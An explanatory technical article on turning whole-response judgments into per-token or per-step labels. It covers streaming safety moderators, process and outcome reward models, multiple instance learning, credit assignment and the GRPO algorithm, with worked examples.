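# Deriving Per-Token Supervision from Judgments on Whole Sequences

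## What is the problem, and where does it arise?

People and programs usually judge a language model's output as a whole. For example, a rater marks a response harmful, or an answer checker marks a solution correct. But training and monitoring often require a label for each token (a word or piece of a word, which the model reads and writes one at a time), each reasoning step, or each turn of a conversation. Researchers in content moderation, mathematical reasoning and reinforcement learning have built methods that turn the single verdict on the whole output, called the sequence label, into labels for its parts, called position labels. These methods differ in accuracy, in the resources they need, and above all in what they assume about how a whole text relates to its parts.

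Suppose a user asks how toxic a common pesticide is, and the model writes four harmless paragraphs on exposure and symptoms, then four more that explain how to synthesise the compound. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives a turn of this kind as an example of how models with safety training still fail. A rater reads all eight paragraphs and marks the response "harmful". An engineer then wants to train a classifier that checks responses as they are generated and cuts them off when they become dangerous. The engineer must decide which tokens the classifier should learn to flag, but the rater's verdict is equally consistent with flagging every token, everything from the fifth paragraph on, or only the few sentences that contain the procedure.

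A classifier that takes each verdict as the label for every token can receive opposite labels for identical text. The same four opening paragraphs could begin a response that stays harmless to the end, and a rater would mark that one "harmless". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models, treats it as a core difficulty that the classifier must make predictions before the full text exists, while its training labels describe the full text.

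Responses that start safe and then turn harmful are uncommon in existing data. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first training corpus of Lenin and colleagues, only 3,122 (2.2%) contain any safe text before the harm. This is partly because models with reduced safety tuning, which tend to comply from the first word, wrote harmful answers for the corpus. But the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, describes a similar bias towards early harm in existing safety datasets. A response that turns harmful early can still contain harmless text afterwards. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model label the sentences of 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, and it marked only 46% of the sentences harmful. The labels include the model's errors, but even a rough figure near half means that a "harmful" verdict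 on a whole response covers a lot of harmless text.

### How a model writes and how a classifier learns

A language model writes from left to right. At each position, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A prefix is the part of a sequence from its start up to a given position. Because of the random draw, one prefix can lead to many endings. A rollout is a completion sampled from a prefix to see how the sequence would end.

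A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "harmful" and "harmless", by computing a probability. Training it takes examples with known labels and a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction lies from its label. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If $p$ is the predicted probability of harm and $y$ is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the loss is

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

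For a harmful example, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the average loss. A classifier that makes a prediction $p_t$ at each of the $T$ tokens of a response has a loss with $T$ terms:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\right].$$

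Each term of the loss needs its own label $y_t$, but the rater supplied only a single $y$ for the whole sequence. Deriving per-token supervision for a classifier means either filling in the missing $y_t$ or rewriting the loss so that it doesn't need them.

### Four settings

**Streaming moderation.** Companies that run chatbots often check responses with a second model, called a guard or moderator. Most guards read the finished response, so the operator must either show the text before the check, when the user may see harmful material, or make the user wait. A streaming moderator avoids this choice by scoring the response while the language model is still writing, and it can stop the response midway. The whole-response verdicts come from human raters in datasets such as BeaverTails, and from other classifiers elsewhere. Li and colleagues used a majority vote of three automated moderation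 systems for the responses they generated themselves.

The moderator learns when to fire from the position labels. It has to find the onset, the first position at which the text so far is harmful. When a response opens with a refusal and then gives the procedure anyway, Lenin and colleagues place the onset where the procedure begins. A moderator can classify the whole response correctly but still misplace the onset. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the predecessor of the Anthropic paper above, warns that a classifier might block every harmful output in a test and still fire too late, after the dangerous information is out. Firing too early is also an error, because an opening such as "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", an example from Lenin and colleagues, could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe.

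**Step verification.** A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before it states an answer. A program can compare that answer with a known solution and label the whole sequence "correct" or "incorrect". An engineer can use position labels to score the reasoning steps, then use those scores to choose among candidate solutions or to abandon a line of reasoning before the model finishes it.

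*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models after their initial training on text, distinguishes two kinds of verifier. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a completed answer as a whole. It usually does this by predicting at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and the user combines these predictions into one score, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect, and its training requires a label at the end of each step. The two can disagree when a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, because an ORM's training data do not mark the error. They can also disagree when a PRM approves a valid algebraic step in a solution that will not reach the right answer.

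**Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards.** In this setting the verdict becomes a reward, a number that training tries to increase. The language model under training is the policy, a rule that chooses the next token. The policy writes a response, a checker or a learned reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$. Lambert gives the general shape of the change:

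$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$. The gradient, marked by the triangle, is the direction to move the parameters to make this token more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ represents how good the token was. The update makes the token more likely in future if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm needs a $\Psi_t$ for every token, but the checker returns only one reward, at the end. Dividing responsibility for a result among the parts that led to it is called credit assignment.

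The value of a prefix is the expected final reward if a given policy writes the rest. The advantage of a token or step is how much it raises or lowers that expected reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy would succeed from a certain prefix 40% of the time, the prefix has a value of 0.4. If the next step raises the chance of success to 70%, that step has an advantage of 0.3. A value estimate resembles an ORM's prediction because both assign a number to every token, but value depends on a particular policy and changes as training changes that policy, whereas an ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions.

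The sequences can be very long. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives typical response lengths of around 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents, models that act over many turns by calling tools and reading the results, can produce even longer sequences. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes a bad tool call at turn 3 and fails, uniform credit, which gives every position the same share of the reward, penalises dozens of sound later actions as much as the mistake. The reward can also measure something other than correctness. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model with a reward of 1 if the team's guard model judged both the reasoning and the final response safe, and 0 otherwise. A safety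 verdict used as a moderation label can therefore also be a reward in reinforcement learning, where it still applies to the whole sequence rather than to individual tokens.

**Feedback tied to a place in the text.** An annotator who judges that a post is hateful can also mark the words that led to the judgment, so that one person supplies both the sequence label and the position labels. Li and colleagues describe two such datasets from 2021, one with marked words and phrases in posts from Twitter and Gab, the other with character-level marks on tweets. Developers use these marks to train models that highlight the offending span. They can also use them to test a moderator that learned from other labels. The Qwen team, for example, asked annotators for the earliest unsafe sentence in a response and checked whether its streaming moderator first flagged a problem there. The idea is older than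 language models. Lambert traces modern preference training back to TAMER, in which people scored an agent's individual actions as it performed a task. With human marks, developers don't have to infer position labels from a sequence label, but the older datasets of marked text transfer poorly to chatbots because their texts are mostly shorter than 200 words and do not resemble what a language model writes.

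### Why the verdict usually covers the whole

The *SingProbe Technical Report* observes that safety datasets typically label only whole responses, and the guards trained on them inherit that format. Much of the reason is that finer labels take more work. In the dataset of Li and colleagues, harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 21 sentences and 416 words. A rater makes one decision to label such a response as a whole, but 21 to label every sentence, each of which depends on the sentences before it, and hundreds to label every word. History also plays a part, because content moderation developed around finished posts and comments, where nobody needed to know at which word the harmful content began.

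In mathematics and programming, whole-sequence judgments have the further advantage that a program can make them. It can compare a final answer with a reference, or run code against tests, millions of times at little expense. Few such checks exist for the intermediate steps of a solution. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang audited in full, 32 explicitly address the problem that intermediate correctness is unavailable or that only a proxy for it exists.

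A judgment on a whole sequence is also often better defined than a label on a single token. Harm can arise from a combination of sentences, and the word "heat" is the same token in a recipe for soup as in a recipe for explosives. For this reason, the Ant Group team doubts that single tokens can have stable safety labels, and in its benchmark it labels prefixes that grow by one sentence at a time. Position labels are therefore scarce partly because of limited budgets and partly because people do not always agree on what such a label should mean.

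### Origins

The reinforcement-learning form of the problem goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Minsky observed that a game of chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss after a vast number of decisions, and a learning program must somehow divide the credit among them. He thought that giving each of a million decisions one-millionth of the credit would work only if the decisions were sufficiently independent, and that even then problem-solving would be weak. As a warning, he cited a system by Friedberg that generated random 64-instruction programs and reinforced individual instructions whenever the whole program succeeded. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together. He was more impressed by Samuel's checkers program, which compared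 its direct evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead. The program could learn from the difference at every move instead of once per game.

The classification form has a separate origin, in drug design. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, wanted to predict whether a molecule would bind to a target. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and a laboratory test shows that the molecule is active without showing which shape did the binding. They compared the task to that of a locksmith who must work out what kind of key opens a supply room when each member of staff hands over a whole key chain. In their formulation an object $m$ has several instances $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ (the shapes, or the keys), an unknown function $g$ labels single instances, and the observed label is

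$$f(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(m_j) = 1 \text{ for at least one } j,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Multiple instance learning (MIL) means learning to classify single items when only groups of items have labels. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) call these groups "bags". Dietterich and colleagues tested algorithms on predicting which molecules smell of musk. Their best algorithm tried to identify the shapes responsible for the smell, and 89% of its predictions were correct. Algorithms that ignored the ambiguity about which shapes were responsible did very badly.

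We can treat a response as the bag and its sentences as the instances, with the response harmful if any sentence is. This is one example of a combining rule, an assumed relation between position labels and the sequence label. The fit is imperfect because whether a sentence is harmful may depend on the text before it, whereas the function $g$ evaluates each shape separately and the shapes are unordered.

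## What does a label on the whole sequence imply about its parts?

Under the rule that Dietterich and colleagues used for molecules, a group is positive if at least one of its members is. The group's label therefore limits which labels its members can have. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) points out that inferring member labels from group labels requires an assumption, such as this rule, about how the two are related. Work on language models mainly uses four such rules, and the choice among them depends on what the position labels mean.

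### Four combining rules

Let $y$ be the sequence label and $y_t$ the label of position $t$, with $T$ positions in all. Content moderation mostly follows the maximum rule,

$$y = \max(y_1, \ldots, y_T),$$

where 1 stands for harmful. The two possible verdicts carry very different amounts of information. "Harmless" fixes every position at 0. "Harmful" excludes only the one labelling in which every position is 0, so almost all of the difficulty lies in the harmful responses.

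The maximum rule fails when parts of a sequence are harmful only in combination. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, gives the example of a classifier that has to find both sand and water in a photograph to recognise a beach. According to *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018), the label "beach" cannot apply to a single segment of the picture. In text, one sentence of a response might give the street where a private person lives, and a later sentence might give the hours at which she walks home alone. A moderator might allow either sentence by itself, but together they help a stalker. An engineer can still use the maximum rule by labelling prefixes instead of sentences, because the prefix becomes harmful once it includes the second fact. But the label then describes all the text so far, not just the last sentence. If the model had written the two facts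 in the opposite order, the prefix would have become harmful at the other sentence.

Step verification usually follows the minimum rule,

$$c = \min(c_1, \ldots, c_T),$$

where 1 stands for correct. This is the maximum rule with the labels reversed, since a solution contains an error if any step does. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, rely on it to train a step verifier from final answers, with a softmax-weighted average in place of a strict maximum. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, adopt it as a grading standard. Their experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, and a solution counted as correct only if every step did. By that standard Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

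The minimum rule always holds in that benchmark because it defines the sequence label. It can fail when a program labels the sequence by comparing only the final answer with a reference. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then states the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

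In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked human experts to find the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH competition set, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets. Fewer than 1% of cases had a wrong answer after faultless steps. A wrong answer is therefore good evidence that some step is wrong, though it doesn't identify the step. The minimum rule also implies that every step is right when the answer is right, and that inference often fails on hard problems.

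Those rates describe models from 2024. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning are extremely rare on MATH-500, a sample of the same competition problems, though Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them instead of people. The paper attributes the low rate to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to reach the right one by accident. When models had to choose the better of two responses and explain why, three of them supported a correct choice with a flawed critique at rates of 26%, 34% and 44%. So a correct result is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when there are few possible results.

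The minimum rule also fails when a model corrects its own mistake, because a sound solution can then contain a wrong step. Jia and colleagues suggest removing the retracted steps and judging only the argument that remains.

Reinforcement learning uses the sum rule,

$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T,$$

in which the total reward $R$ is the sum of rewards for single steps. *RUDDER* (2018) used this to spread a delayed reward over the steps before it, a technique called return decomposition. In the least-squares version, which *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) takes as its starting point, a model predicts a reward $\hat r$ for each action $a_t$ in its situation $s_t$, and training makes the predictions add up to the observed total by minimising

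$$\Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

averaged over many sequences. Uniform credit is the special case in which every step gets $R/T$.

The sum rule also fails when parts work only together. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas and gets a reward of 1 if it contains both and 0 otherwise. Each lemma alone gets 0, but together they get 1, so no fixed pair of rewards adds up correctly in every case. The rule holds again if a lemma's reward can depend on what the proof already contains, because the first lemma can then get 0 and the second 1. But the rule then hardly constrains the rewards, since step rewards can be chosen to add up to any total.

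Finally, there is the last-position rule,

$$y = y_T,$$

where $y_T$ is the label of the complete text, seen as the longest prefix. Value estimates obey it, because once the sequence is finished the expected reward is simply the reward. Prefix labels for harm or error obey it as well, provided that a bad prefix stays bad however it continues. The rule is almost a tautology for a judge who has read everything, and for the same reason it yields no information about earlier positions.

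A label on the whole sequence is unreliable when the judge sees only the end of it. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. On one set of tasks, the judges' accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57 when runs exceeded 16 steps, and the share of failed runs they judged successful rose from 0.20 to 0.37. The paper attributes this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which are not enough to confirm that a long task was completed.

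### What "blame" can mean

A combining rule relates position labels to the sequence label, but it leaves open what a bad label on one position means. Consider a model that must find the area of a rectangle with perimeter 30 whose length is twice its width, and writes five steps:

1. Call the width w and the length 2w.
2. The perimeter is 6w, so 6w = 30.
3. Therefore w = 6.
4. The length is 12.
5. The area is 6 × 12 = 72.

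Step 3 is wrong, since w should be 5. Steps 4 and 5 follow validly from step 3. Suppose the model is weak, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 50, is 0.4 at the start and 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0 after steps 1 through 5. The chance is still above zero after step 3 because the model occasionally goes back and corrects this kind of mistake.

Blaming a step can mean that the step is bad in itself. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) calls such a step a native error, and calls a valid step that rests on a wrong premise an accumulation error. To separate the two, the paper first has a language model identify which earlier steps each step depends on, then checks the step against those premises alone.

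A label can also mean that the prefix up to that point is bad. Jia and colleagues label prefixes because, they argue, the correctness of an individual step is no longer well defined after an error. Their labels can change from good to bad but never back. This matches the first-error convention, under which steps before the first mistake count as correct, while the mistaken step and everything after it count as incorrect or are left out of the data.

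Blaming a step may instead mean that it lowered the chance of success. If $V_t$ is the value of the prefix after step $t$, the measure is $V_t - V_{t-1}$, the advantage of the step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this measure to decide whether a step is correct, subtracting a reward model's score at the end of the previous step from its score at the end of the current one. The measure can differ from a mathematician's judgment, because a correct step lowers the chance of success if it leads into algebra that the model handles badly, and a wrong step barely lowers it if the model nearly always recovers.

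A weaker meaning is that the step predicts the result. A model may write "this is getting complicated" mostly in solutions that are already failing. The phrase is then a useful warning sign for a monitor, but deleting it would not make those solutions succeed. Zhang warns that scores from PRMs, learned value models and AI judges are only predictions of this sort until someone checks them against actual continuations or replacements.

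### Credit by replacement

The remaining meaning is causal: a different step here would have changed the result. Zhang defines it for a unit $u$, which may be a token, a step, a turn or a tool call:

$$\text{credit}(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid z, a, \rho\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim q}\left[R \mid z, a', \rho\right].$$

Here $a$ is what the model wrote at $u$, and $a'$ is the reference action, a substitute drawn from a stated distribution $q$. Both versions of the sequence start from the same restored situation $z$, which is everything just before $u$ that could affect the outcome. The symbol $\rho$ specifies which policy continues the sequence and for how long, who scores the result, and how the random draws work. Causal credit is the average difference in reward between the two versions.

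A step's causal credit depends on the reference action, which is the step substituted for it. Suppose the same model writes a fresh step 3 and then the rest of the solution. The average reward is then the value of the prefix before step 3, or 0.6, so the credit is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which equals the advantage. If the substitute is instead the correct step, w = 5, and the model succeeds from there with a chance of 0.8, the credit is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The choice makes a larger difference at step 4. A fresh step from the same model gives a credit of 0, but a substitute that goes back and corrects the width, again with a 0.8 chance of success, gives −0.7. Step 4 then gets as much blame as the mistake in step 3, even though it is valid, because the model could have corrected the width there.

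The continuation policy matters as much as the substitute step. If someone corrects step 3 but keeps steps 4 and 5 word for word, the answer is still 72, and the credit of step 3 is 0. Suppose instead that a stronger model takes over, and its chance of success is 0.9 after step 2 and 0.8 after the faulty step 3. The same mistake then has a credit of only −0.1, measured against a fresh step from that model. A claim that a step "caused" a failure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the substitute and the continuation policy.

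Zhang shows that, with those choices fixed, the average difference over repeated pairs of runs is an unbiased estimate of the credit, provided both runs in a pair start from the same restored state and follow the same protocol. Comparing old solutions that contain a step with others that don't doesn't give the same guarantee, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For text from a single model, restoring the state mostly means supplying the same prefix again. In agent runs, part of the state may be hidden, in which case text and outcomes alone may not be enough to determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

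The table below applies each meaning to the example. The row for repairs assumes that error-free work from step 3 onwards leaves a chance of 0.8, and that replacing step 1 or step 2 with an equally correct step would change nothing.

| Meaning of the label | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step is bad in itself | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Prefix is now bad | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
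| Change in the chance of success | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Credit against a fresh step from the same model | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Credit against a step that repairs the solution | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Predicted chance of success after the step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Step 3 counts as bad in every row. The judgment of step 4 varies by row. It contains no error of its own, belongs to a bad prefix, leaves the chance of success unchanged, and is a missed opportunity if the alternative was a repair. The arithmetic in step 5 is valid, but the step lowers the chance of success because it commits the model to a wrong answer. The prediction for step 1 is only 0.5 even though the step helped, because most of the uncertainty comes from how hard the problem is for this model.

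Published datasets differ in how they label steps that build on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues label all such steps incorrect, including steps 4 and 5 here. Mukherjee and colleagues would put both in the separate accumulation category. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because they consider the status of later steps debatable. A verifier can therefore do well on their benchmark whatever it predicts for step 4, so a good score doesn't show which meaning it has learned.

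How to combine the scores also depends on what they mean. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish a score for whether a step is correct from an estimate of later success. Multiplying the scores or taking the minimum makes sense for the first kind, because one wrong step should make the whole solution count as wrong. It makes little sense for estimates of success. For example, if a correct solution's estimated chance of success rises through 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to 1.0, the product is about 0.22 and the minimum is 0.5, and only the last score reflects that the solution is correct. Their experiments on using PRMs to choose among eight candidate solutions support this argument. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on estimates of success, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained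 on judgments of correctness by people or by a language model.

Even when the step scores are all of one kind, the rule for combining them affects which solution is selected. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers the minimum, the last score and the average. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compares several rules on identical step scores, including the product and the geometric mean, which is the $T$-th root of the product and so does not shrink merely because a solution has more steps. With a PRM from the Qwen team and 32 candidates per problem, these two rules selected different solutions for 216 of 500 competition problems, but they produced nearly the same number of correct final answers, 372 for the product and 369 for the geometric mean. Comparing only the number of correct final answers would therefore miss how often the rule changes the selected reasoning.

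### How many labellings fit one verdict

Even when the combining rule and the meaning of the position labels are settled, one verdict rarely determines those labels. The harmful responses in the dataset of Li and colleagues average about 21 sentences. For a response of that length, the maximum rule makes $2^{21} - 1$ (2,097,151) labellings consistent with the verdict "harmful". Knowing that exactly 10 of the 21 sentences are harmful would still leave 352,716. If the labels instead describe prefixes, and a harmful prefix stays harmful, only 21 labellings remain, one for each sentence at which the harm could begin. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the assumption about prefixes, because the verdict excludes only the labelling that contains no harm.

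Judging more responses helps only if a sentence's label is assumed not to depend on context. Under the maximum rule, every sentence in a harmless response is harmless, so with this assumption, a sentence that appears in one harmless response is harmless everywhere. The assumption is doubtful for text, and even if it held, two sentences that always appear together could not be told apart.

Under the sum rule the number of solutions is infinite. In the rectangle example the model began with an expected reward of 0.4 and ended with 0, so the five steps have to share −0.4. Uniform credit gives each step −0.08. Another division gives 0 to the first four steps and −0.4 to the last. The changes in the chance of success, +0.1, +0.1, −0.5, 0 and −0.1, also add up to −0.4. To produce further divisions, choose any number $\Phi_t$ for the situation after each step and set

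$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}.$$

When we add up the new rewards, each intermediate $\Phi_t$ is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by $\Phi_T - \Phi_0$. If both of these are 0, the total stays the same. This is the undiscounted case of potential shaping, one of the transformations that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses to describe how far data can determine a reward function. The paper shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data.

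Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the application. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of the ambiguity if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in it. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, so a training run that reached the optimum would produce an equally good policy under any of these divisions. Real training stops well short of the optimum, however, and the division affects how quickly and steadily a model learns. Streaming moderation and step verification are not tolerant, because they need to identify the right position, and two labellings that fit the same verdict can point to different positions.

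## What happens if every position gets the sequence's label?

The simplest way to fill in missing position labels is to copy the sequence label to every position. A classifier trained this way learns to predict how a response will turn out instead of marking where the harm is. In reinforcement learning, the copied reward still moves the policy in the right direction on average, but with a lot of random error.

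### A classifier learns a forecast

Suppose many responses in the training data open with the same prefix, and raters marked a fraction $q$ of those responses harmful. Copying then gives the prefix the label 1 in a fraction $q$ of its appearances and 0 in the rest. If the classifier predicts $p$ there, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\left[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is zero only at $p = q$. The loss falls until $p$ reaches $q$ and rises after it, so the best prediction is

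$$p = P(y = 1 \mid x_{1:t}),$$

the probability that the whole response is harmful given its first $t$ tokens.

The response about pesticides has four harmless paragraphs followed by a synthesis procedure. If half of the responses with that opening go on to the procedure, the best prediction on the opening is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69. A classifier that correctly scores the opening as harmless, at 0.01, has a much higher average loss of 2.31. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a case like this to argue against the plain loss, and replaces it with one that gives little weight to tokens the classifier scores as harmless. In another dataset, where only one in ten of these responses turns harmful, the best prediction is 0.1. The opening and the point where harm begins are the same in both datasets, but the best prediction differs because it depends on the mix of responses collected.

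The forecast can also be high where the text is harmless. It can approach 1 at a heading that nearly always introduces a procedure, before any dangerous detail appears, and it stays near 1 through a harmless closing paragraph. A typical ORM learns the same kind of forecast for correctness instead of harm.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, object that copying a response's label to every position marks generic openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever the response is unsafe. This is true of individual labels, but over a large dataset the same openings also receive "safe" labels, and the classifier learns the average. The objection has more force for long prefixes. Most of these occur only once, so the averaging depends on the classifier treating similar prefixes alike. Kavumba and colleagues instead sample 16 continuations of a prefix, score each with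 a guard model, and train on the mean score. A copied label is a noisier version of the same estimate, based on the one continuation in the dataset.

They want their moderator to forecast harm so that it can stop a response before the harm appears. A response that has only reached "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing dangerous yet, but an operator may already want to stop it. In 92.6% of 813 harmful responses, their 8-billion-parameter moderator fired by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked, compared with 89.9% for a Qwen moderator of the same size trained to detect harm that has already begun. That test doesn't penalize firing early, since every response in it is harmful. On harmless responses that resemble harmful ones, the two had nearly equal false-alarm rates (4.5% and 4.6%), though a 3-billion-parameter version of their moderator did worse than Qwen's 4-billion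 one (6.0% against 4.9%).

*ForeSight* (2026) goes further and predicts whether the finished response will be harmful from the language model's internal state after a single token. Such a forecast could also help an operator choose which responses to send to a slower, more accurate check. But it is a poor basis for blocking text. If a moderator blocks every response at a prefix with a forecast of 0.5, half of the blocked responses would have been harmless. The forecast also can't identify which passage is harmful.

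### Why a shared reward is right on average

In reinforcement learning the aim is to raise the expected reward $J$, the average of $R$ over the responses that the policy writes. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. This leads to

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

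The REINFORCE algorithm (Williams, 1992) estimates this gradient by sampling responses and averaging the expression in brackets. It multiplies every token's term by the reward of the whole response, which Zhang calls the crudest form of credit assignment in use. The estimate is still unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true gradient.

To see why, fix a prefix $s$ and consider every token $a$ that could follow it. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward after choosing $a$. The average contribution at this position is

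$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The token probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and without the factor $Q$ the sum would be zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

We can therefore subtract from $Q$ any number that doesn't depend on $a$. If we subtract the value of the prefix, the multiplier becomes the token's advantage, so copying the reward to every token has the same average effect as giving each token its own advantage. If the choice of token doesn't affect the result, $Q$ is the same for every $a$ and the average contribution is zero.

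This cancellation takes many samples. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" or "Okay", at equal odds, and then picks one of two methods, also at equal odds. The opening word has no effect on the result. The first method always succeeds and the second succeeds 80% of the time, so the overall success rate is 0.9. If one parameter controls the log-odds of each choice, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for one option and −0.5 for the other. The average update towards the better method is

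$$0.5 \times 1.0 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.05.$$

For the opening word, the same calculation gives 0. But every correct response pushes the model by 0.5 towards whichever opening word it used. Averaged over 100 responses, these pushes typically leave a random remainder of about 0.047, nearly as large as the real signal of 0.05.

Subtracting a number, called a baseline, from the reward reduces this noise. Here a baseline of 0.9 gives correct responses a multiplier of 0.1 and wrong ones −0.9. The random remainder for the opening word falls to 0.015, while the average update towards the better method is still 0.05. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) includes the general proof that a baseline adds no bias as long as it doesn't depend on the token it is applied to. It may depend on the prefix, as it does in methods that estimate advantages token by token.

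A single baseline for the whole response does not separate its good steps from its bad ones. In the rectangle example, the chance of success was 0.4 at the start, so with a baseline of 0.4 every token of the failed solution gets −0.4, including the two correct opening steps. Those steps get a positive value on average only because, in other samples, they lead to the right answer more than half the time.

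*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) describes the same inefficiency in models that answer questions about images, where tokens with little connection to the image still get full-size updates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes the extreme case and rewards responses by coin flip, so no token affects the reward. The expected gradient is then zero, although any particular batch can still change the model.

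### GRPO

A trainer needs a baseline for each question, since questions differ in difficulty. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a simple method called leave-one-out, which samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Generating the extra answers takes time.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples a group of answers. An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the value of each prefix, usually a model about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, it gives every token of answer $i$ the advantage

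$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Every token of the two correct answers gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and every token of the six wrong answers gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. This includes the tokens of a needless digression in a correct answer and of a sound first step in a wrong one.

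| Correct answers out of 8 | Tokens of correct answers | Tokens of wrong answers | Correct, without the division | Wrong, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | no wrong answers | 0 | no wrong answers |
| 0 | no correct answers | 0 | no correct answers | 0 |

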